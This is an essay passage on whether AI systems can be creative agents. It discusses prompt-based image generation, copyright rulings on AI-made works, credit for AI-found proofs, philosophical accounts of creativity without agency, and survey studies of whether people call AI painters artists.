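In *Wired* in 2022, the philosopher Raphaël Millière compared making pictures with image generators to curating. The comparison fits someone who sorts through hundreds of results better than someone who types one sentence and accepts the first picture. Pearson and colleagues cite Ted Nannicelli, who noted in 2025 that the output of generative AI departs from the intentions of both programmers and prompters.

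A prompt can settle little of what appears in a picture, as an example in the US Copyright Office's January 2025 copyright report shows. The prompt described a cat in glasses and a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. It didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, and the resulting picture included a human hand that nobody had requested. A patron who orders a portrait of his daughter in a blue dress decides about as much without being the painter.

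### One picture from prompt to print

Some people do far more than type a single prompt. In 2022, Jason Allen won first prize for amateur digital art at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture made with the image generator Midjourney. Cross describes Allen's process in *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant*. Allen told the Copyright Office that he had entered prompts and revisions at least 624 times.

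| Stage | What Allen decided | What Midjourney settled |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a prompt | The subject and style, as far as words could specify them | Nothing yet |
| Generating pictures | Nothing | The figures, composition, light and colours |
| Revising | Which results were promising, and how to change the prompt | The details of every new picture |
| Choosing | Which picture to keep, and when to stop generating | Nothing |
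| Editing in Photoshop | What to change by hand | Nothing |
| Printing and entering | To put it on canvas and submit it | Nothing |

Allen's purpose was to show people how good such pictures could be. He also judged the results and decided when to continue, change or stop. But he didn't decide where most of the light would fall or how most of the folds in a dress would hang. He was much more the agent in choosing and finishing the picture than in drawing it.

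Allen's case for authorship rests largely on his revisions. The Copyright Office's 2025 report says that revising a prompt only re-rolls the dice, because it gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. This is right if the attempts are unrelated. If a generator offers four pictures at a time, someone who requests ten separate batches and keeps the best picture has chosen one from 40.

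The user has more influence if each round builds on the previous choice. If the user picks one picture out of four and asks for four variations on it, ten rounds contain 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of choices, and each choice affects all the later pictures. A film director who responds to each take before asking for another has similar influence. The user still can't choose a picture that the generator never produces, and may not know what a change of wording will do. Cross contrasts this with a photographer, who could in principle know exactly how a filter will change a photograph.

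What a model produces depends partly on who writes the prompts. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage (2025)* compared professional artists with laypeople using the same image generator. The artists made more accurate copies of given pictures and, when asked to depart from them, more original pictures. This supports the claim that skilled prompters contribute something of their own. But when GPT-4o wrote the prompts, it matched the artists at copying and outperformed them on the creative task, so skilled prompting doesn't have to come from a person.

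Some artists treat the exchange with the generator as the work itself. For *Critically Extant* (2022), Sofia Crespo used an image generator to picture endangered species. Her picture of the Taurus gudgeon, a small Turkish freshwater fish, hardly looks like a fish, because there are few pictures of the species online. Cross suggests that we can view such images like photographs of a performance, as a record of what the artist did. On this view, Crespo clearly produced the work, because the work consists of her exploration. But we can still ask who or what produced the picture of the fish.

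### Copyright and the authorship of proofs

The Copyright Office refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* in September 2023. In the ruling, which Cross quotes, its review board said Allen's "sole contribution to the Midjourney Image was inputting the text prompt". The Office similarly concluded in its 2025 report that prompts alone don't currently give a user enough control to be the author, but that copyright can protect what a person adds, such as edits or a creative arrangement of generated pictures.

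*Thaler v. Perlmutter* tested whether the machine could be the author instead. Stephen Thaler had applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his "Creativity Machine" as its only author. In March 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that US copyright law requires a human author. It relied on provisions that make little sense for a machine, such as those that tie the length of copyright to the author's life and pass rights to surviving family. The court didn't decide whether Thaler himself was the author, because he hadn't raised that argument in time. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place.

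Mathematicians have no equivalent of the Copyright Office, and in 2026 they disagree about whose name belongs on a proof. Quanta Magazine reported in November that OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans.

If these rules determined who exercised agency, a model could become an agent by being transferred from OpenAI to Anthropic, without any change in how it found a proof. Copyright law would give equally odd results. In the United States, an employer is normally the legal author of what its employees write at work, so a greeting-card company can be the author of a verse whose rhymes an employee chose. Britain's 1988 copyright act gave computer-generated works a legal author, whoever made the arrangements necessary to create them, so the same picture could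 have a legal author in Britain but none in the United States.

Credit rules serve purposes besides identifying an agent. Copyright rewards people for making and publishing new work, and a picture can take judgement to make even if nobody may own it. Readers use a mathematician's name on a paper to know whom to ask about a gap in the proof, and universities use it to help decide whom to hire. The signatories of the Leiden Declaration could, without contradiction, believe that Claude understood its proof and still want only people to receive credit.

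The name on a proof may not identify a particular producer. Anthropic uses "Claude" for a family of models with different weights, for the character those models play, and for the assistant in any one conversation. The byline of the paper about invariant subspaces doesn't specify whether "Claude" refers to the weights, the character or the run that found the proof.

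## Explaining good production without agency

Asking which thing is the agent assumes there is one. Several philosophers and psychologists think a process can produce creative work without an agent, as evolution produced the peacock's tail. If they are right, we can explain how a language model writes a good sonnet without mentioning anyone's purpose or understanding. Their accounts differ in how many of Gaut's conditions they keep. The spilled paint is a useful test of each account, because hardly anyone thinks the person who tripped was being creative.

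### Judging only the product

The psychologist Teresa Amabile drops all of the conditions. She defines AI creativity as the production of highly novel yet appropriate ideas, solutions or other outputs by autonomous machines. In a passage that Pearson and colleagues quote, she writes that judges "shouldn't need to know where a product came from". They should compare it with other products in its domain and ask whether it suits the task. Similarly, in her best-known research method, experts independently rate products such as collages, and a collage counts as creative if they agree that it is.

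This approach is convenient when people disagree about who produced a work. The composer David Cope wrote a program, nicknamed Emmy, that found patterns in a composer's works and built new pieces in the same style. Stokes and Paul, in *Naturalistic Approaches to Creativity*, report that listeners often couldn't tell Emmy's pieces from human ones, and that some were very good. They suggest that the pieces may be creative by psychologists' standard definition, but leave open whether the creative agent was Emmy, Cope or both together. Amabile's judges could rate the music without deciding who the agent was.

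If the spilled paint forms a new and beautiful pattern, the judges should call the painting creative. That is less odd than it sounds, as long as they don't also call the person who spilled the paint creative. But judging only the product can't distinguish that person from a painter who made the same pattern on purpose. It also lets a coincidence count against a work. If two poets who have never met write the same sonnet a week apart, the second sonnet isn't novel in its domain, although the second poet did everything the first one did.

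Currie and Turner (2023), in *Creativity Without Agency*, develop a version of this view that also covers processes. They propose that a process is creative if its products reward aesthetic attention and learning about the process deepens that attention. Their main example is the horned and frilled skulls of the dinosaur group that includes *Triceratops*. They accept that thrashing around in a dark room full of paint would be a creative process if it produced a brilliant painting, and deny only that the person would deserve praise.

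A drawback of judging creativity by the product alone is that almost anything might be creative, including the geology behind a volcanic crater and, in some settings, whatever formed a mud puddle. Currie and Turner reply that people don't treat most puddles as worth much attention, and that it may be right to call geological processes creative. They also consider counting only products that make us wonder how they came about. But if how a product came about affects whether it is creative, we are no longer judging the product alone.

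### Flair in evolution

Currie and Turner's other argument keeps part of Gaut's idea of flair. It starts from Boden's three kinds of creativity: combining familiar things, exploring a space of possibilities, and transforming that space. Evolution does all three. Sexual reproduction mixes the parents' genes, mutation and selection explore the space of possible bodies, and the arrival of many-celled life transformed that space by allowing bodies far larger than any single cell. Currie and Turner say a process has flair if it works in these ways, is sensitive to its context, is spontaneous, and prompts us to ask how it produced its results.

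Evolution differs from the spilled paint because selection isn't random, even though mutations largely are. Suppose 1% of a population carries a gene that gives its carriers 1% more offspring. Ignoring chance and the complications of sex, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, so carriers make up half the population after about 460 generations. Nothing in the studio favours beautiful splashes over ugly ones in this way. Insensitivity to context is the main reason to exclude the spill, since a spill can also combine familiar colours, surprise us and make us ask how it happened.

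Programmers can use the same process to produce drawings. Stokes and Paul describe simulated robots, each with a network of only 42 connections, whose behaviour evolved over hundreds of generations. A robot lost points for hitting a wall and gained them for raising its pen over an existing line or lowering it elsewhere. After 500 generations, one robot drew a line around the edge of its area and then swept back and forth across it, gaining points at each crossing. Nobody programmed this behaviour, and the robot presumably didn't intend to make a picture. Stokes and Paul admit that the result is "not much to look at", but the process fits Currie and Turner's description fairly well. Like selection, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common, and Currie and Turner name sophisticated AI as an obvious candidate for flair without agency.

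Their account does not require purpose or understanding, which they regard as how people achieve flair, not as what makes a process creative. They think we lose little, because we can still admire a dinosaur's frill. But we lose more if we are interested in the producer. The Swiss engineer Georges de Mestral spent about eight years developing Velcro after noticing how burrs clung to his trousers and his dog. He switched from cotton to nylon because cotton wore out too quickly, and he could have explained this to a colleague. Evolution has also replaced materials that wore out, but the process involved no reasoning that could be explained in this way.

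Currie and Turner admit that we could recognise two kinds of creativity, one intentional and one not, although they slightly prefer a single kind. Recognising two kinds seems better for thinking about agency in production, because we can call evolution creative and still describe how de Mestral differed from it.

### Tuned guitars and songwriters

Langland-Hassan, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, looks for something between accident and intention. When you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, the strings harmonise, which is neither an accident nor something the guitar intends. Training similarly tunes a neural network's millions of parameters. Langland-Hassan thinks genes and experience tuned the songwriter Neil Young, whose songs can come from his subconscious without being flukes. Young says he stops writing as soon as he starts thinking, and begins again when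 an idea comes "out of nowhere".

This account excludes the spilled paint because nothing had tuned the pots, the canvas or the person who tripped to produce good pictures. It keeps Gaut's view that creative work can't be pure luck, but drops his requirement of a purpose.

However, tuning explains a product's quality better than its novelty. A guitar isn't creative, because somebody else tuned it and it produces the same chord every time. Pearson and colleagues similarly object that one good output could be a fluke, and that a system that keeps producing the same thing isn't creative, however well tuned it is.

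Language models can produce many different good answers. Langland-Hassan cites a 2023 study in which Erik Guzik and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard creativity test eight times. Test-takers do such things as list alternative uses for an object. The questions are copyrighted, so they are unlikely to have been in the training text. GPT-4's best session matched or beat the best of 24 undergraduates on the number, variety and originality of its answers. But the test scores only the answers, so it can't show whether tuning or agency produced them.

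Young's songwriting also involves more agency than the comparison with a guitar suggests. He sits down to write, notices when he has started to force an idea, and stops. He may not intend any particular line, but he has a purpose and is monitoring his work. *Creativity, Spontaneity, and Merit* describes such cases better. Artists have "aspirational aims", such as writing an insightful poem, and can adopt them without knowing what would achieve them. The resulting process can be effortless and beyond rational control, yet still involve "spontaneous agency". So a song that comes from the subconscious doesn't show that creativity is possible without agency.

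Langland-Hassan thinks general-purpose models may lack an individual perspective because their training data includes almost everyone's work. He says models trained on small, carefully chosen collections may become more common, and leaves open whether they will give a stronger impression of an individual viewpoint. Even if such a model wrote more recognisable sonnets, that would not by itself show that it was an agent, since a guitar also has a recognisable sound.

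### Flair without intentions

Helliwell changes only one of Gaut's conditions, replacing understanding with skill. Unlike Currie and Turner, she keeps the requirement of a goal, and she argues that AI systems can act purposively even though they have no intentional mental states. Her account easily excludes the person who spilled the paint, because that person had no relevant goal and used no skill.

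She calls this flair "non-agential" because she takes full agency to require such states. But a system that pursues a goal skilfully, judges hard cases and evaluates its own work has most of what makes up agency in production, and computer scientists would already call it an agent. If her argument succeeds, it shows that flair doesn't require intentions, but not that flair can exist without any agency.

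Helliwell also says that only agents can understand. If this is true by definition, no experiment could show that a non-agent understands anything. But if understanding consists of abilities, Claude's proof about invariant subspaces is evidence of understanding whether or not Claude has intentions. In that case, there is less need in mathematics to explain good work by skill instead of understanding.

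### Creative ability and its signs

Pearson and colleagues treat features like Gaut's as evidence of creativity without requiring any of them. In their view, a creative producer is organised so that it can make new and valuable things repeatedly, and not at random. They call this *creative ability*. Unlike skill, it doesn't require a history of learning or practice. We usually can't see how a producer is organised, so we infer its ability from signs. The table applies their signs to a model that writes birthday sonnets, and adds a way each sign could mislead us.

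| Sign | Example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated performance | It writes ten good sonnets in ten attempts | Someone may have hidden the failures |
| Unpredictability that isn't random | The sonnets differ, but they all make sense | Different words may hide a single formula |
| Intention and explanation | It announces an ending, reaches it and explains the choice | It may have invented the explanation afterwards |
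| Design | Its developers trained it to write good verse | The training may have failed |
| Responsiveness | It rewrites a line when a reader objects | It may give in to every objection |

The spilled paint was a fluke, because anyone who knocked the pots over again would probably make a mess. Emily Brontë wrote only one novel, *Wuthering Heights*, but it was not a fluke. Pearson and colleagues point out that she planned it carefully and overcame many obstacles in writing it, so we can infer that she could have written another.

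Repeated success can be strong evidence of creative ability. Suppose random splashing produces a good picture once in 100 attempts, and a producer with creative ability succeeds half the time. A good picture is 50 times as likely from the second producer. If we start with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a producer has creative ability, one good picture raises them to 1 to 20, a second to 2.5 to 1, and a third to 125 to 1. But this works only if we have seen every attempt. If someone shows us the best three pictures out of 300, we have learned almost nothing, since random splashing would also produce about three good ones. People often select the pictures they share from image generators in this way.

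Pearson and colleagues overstate one of their examples of responsiveness. They say a generative adversarial network evaluates its outputs and adapts them if they don't fit the prompt. But an ordinary network of this kind has no prompt, and the evaluation happens during training. A language model that revises its story after a complaint is a better example.

The main weakness of their account is that it explains very little. Saying that a model writes good sonnets because it has the ability to write them rules out luck, but it doesn't tell us how the model does it. The ability might depend on planning each rhyme, on searching through thousands of drafts or on a collection of narrow rules. These differ greatly in how much agency they involve, and a reader who sees only ten good sonnets can't tell which one the model used.

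The account also doesn't remove agency completely. Pearson and colleagues use "agent" for any goal-directed system and reject only the requirement of *conscious* intentions. They also treat "goal-directed" as "non-random", which is too loose, because it would make a river goal-directed just for running downhill.

### Agency without intelligence

By contrast, the philosopher Luciano Floridi accepts in *AI as Agency without Intelligence* (2025) that AI systems are agents but denies that they are intelligent. In his view, engineers have found ways to make machines act successfully without intelligence.

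Floridi's standard for agency is low. In a 2004 paper, he and Jeff Sanders counted a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without being directly prompted by them, and can change the rules that govern those changes. A pot of paint fails this test, but an LLM agent that keeps notes on its failed drafts and works differently next time plausibly passes it.

Floridi seems to disagree with Helliwell, who calls AI's flair non-agential. Yet they could agree on every fact about a particular model, including that it works towards goals, adapts to feedback and doesn't understand what it writes. They would then disagree only about how to use the word "agent". Experiments can't settle that, but they can test the claim that models lack understanding, which was easier to defend when models failed at most new problems.

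*'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* instead denies that language models are creative. It distinguishes *productivity*, the power to build new structures from given elements, from *creativity*, the use of that power in ways that suit a situation without being caused by it. The distinction comes from Descartes by way of the linguist Noam Chomsky, who says that circumstances may incline people to speak but don't compel them to. On this account, even an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős shows only productivity, because prompts and other identifiable stimuli in a model's surroundings determine when and how it uses its powers. The spilled paint presumably wouldn't show even productivity, since no system of rules combined the colours.

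Chomsky's own objection to the psychologist B. F. Skinner counts against this argument. Skinner explained speech as a response to stimuli, and Chomsky replied that we can identify the supposed stimulus only after hearing the response. The same is true of much of what models write. Nobody could predict from a request for a birthday sonnet that the model would compare the woman's mother to a lighthouse. If the request still counts as the stimulus, then a poet who accepts a commission is also responding to a stimulus. The argument is stronger against a chatbot that writes only when asked, but that restriction applies to when it writes rather than how.

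### Whom people call an artist

Many of these accounts appeal to how people talk about creativity, which researchers have begun to study directly. *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Art?* (Mikalonytė and Kneer, 2022) reports two experiments with 693 people in total. In the first, 254 people in the United States each read one of four short stories about a painter. The painter was either a human or an autonomous robot, and either decided to make an abstract painting or accidentally knocked paint onto a canvas while cleaning the studio. They then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the painting was art, that an artist had made it, and that the painter had wanted and intended to make it.

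The table gives the differences between average ratings, measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | "The painting is art" | "The painting was made by an artist" |
|---|---|---|
| Human rated above robot | 0.33 | 1.18 |
| Intentional rated above accidental | 0.30 | 0.41 |

People were nearly as willing to call the robot's painting art as the human's, but much less willing to call the robot an artist. If the ratings followed bell curves, the human's average rating would be higher than about 63% of the robot's ratings on the first statement and about 88% on the second. Whether the painter acted on purpose made less difference than Gaut might expect, even though the accident was almost exactly his example.

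One of the stories said that the robot "decides to create a piece of art", but the average ratings of its desire, belief and intention were not significantly above the middle of the scale, while those of the human who acted on purpose were. The more strongly participants agreed that the painter had wanted to make a painting, the more they tended to call the painter an artist (a correlation of 0.53) and to call the painting art (0.35). These correlations don't show which judgement came first. Someone who has already decided that a robot can't be an artist may be reluctant to say that it wanted to paint.

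*The Folk Concept of Art* (Mikalonytė and Kneer, 2023) reports a later pair of experiments with 888 people. The experiments varied whether someone had created a painting or piece of music intentionally, whether it had aesthetic value and whether institutions recognised it as art. The results suggest that people require none of these to call something art. The paper also reports that people sometimes call an object art without considering its creator an artist. This is good evidence that people judge products and producers separately. It gives some support to judging art by the product alone, but none to calling the producer an agent.

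*Creative Agents* (Moruzzi, 2023) describes a July 2021 survey of 161 people. They read about a human, an AI system or both together painting a picture and discovering a vaccine, and rated the agency, creativity and authorship involved. They rated the AI systems significantly lower in agency and creativity than humans doing the same task. The more agency they saw in a producer, the more creative they judged it. Most people who commented on the mixed teams called the AI a tool. Moruzzi warns that people might answer differently now that they can talk to AI systems in ordinary language, which could mislead them into treating the systems as self-aware.

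In a more recent survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by various dates.

| By | Median researcher | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| 2100 | 70% | 60% |

At least half the public therefore thought it very unlikely that such systems already existed. Pearson and colleagues use this survey to argue that people who call AI creative aren't simply assuming it is conscious. That is plausible, but the people who call AI creative might be the minority who do think it is conscious. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people both questions.

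Pearson and colleagues' own counts of the phrase "creative AI" in books and online news are much weaker evidence, because they rise whenever people write more about AI. Suppose one in every 1,000 mentions of AI is "creative AI". If mentions of AI grow from 100,000 to 1 million, the phrase goes from 100 uses to 1,000, even though nobody has become more willing to call AI creative. The news counts are also absolute numbers, so they can rise just because the collection contains more text from later years. Both counts stop in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they leave out nearly everything people have written about it. A better measure would be the share of statements about AI that sincerely call it creative.

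### Whether usage can settle what agency is

Pearson and colleagues think that a theory of creativity should broadly fit how people use the word. That is reasonable, since a definition of "creative" that excluded most poets would be about something else. The same goes for "agent". But usage can only help settle what the word means, and calling language models agents would not make them plan their rhymes any further ahead.

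People may also say things about machines that they don't literally believe. *Musical agency and collaboration in the digital age*, by Roberts and Krueger, explores the idea that musicians who work with generative systems, and people who enjoy the results, are playing an elaborate game of make-believe. Within the game, the system is a real singer or improviser, as Hamlet is a real prince within the play. If so, counting how often people call a system a singer would only show how popular the game is.

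Mikalonytė and Kneer themselves say that people's intuitions shouldn't be decisive, partly because people readily project human traits onto machines. Surveys can still show which facts people think matter. Researchers could tell one group that a model planned the ending of its couplet and another that it improvised, then ask both whether the model is a poet. If the answers differed, planning would be part of what people mean by "poet". Researchers would still have to look inside the model to find out whether it had planned the ending.
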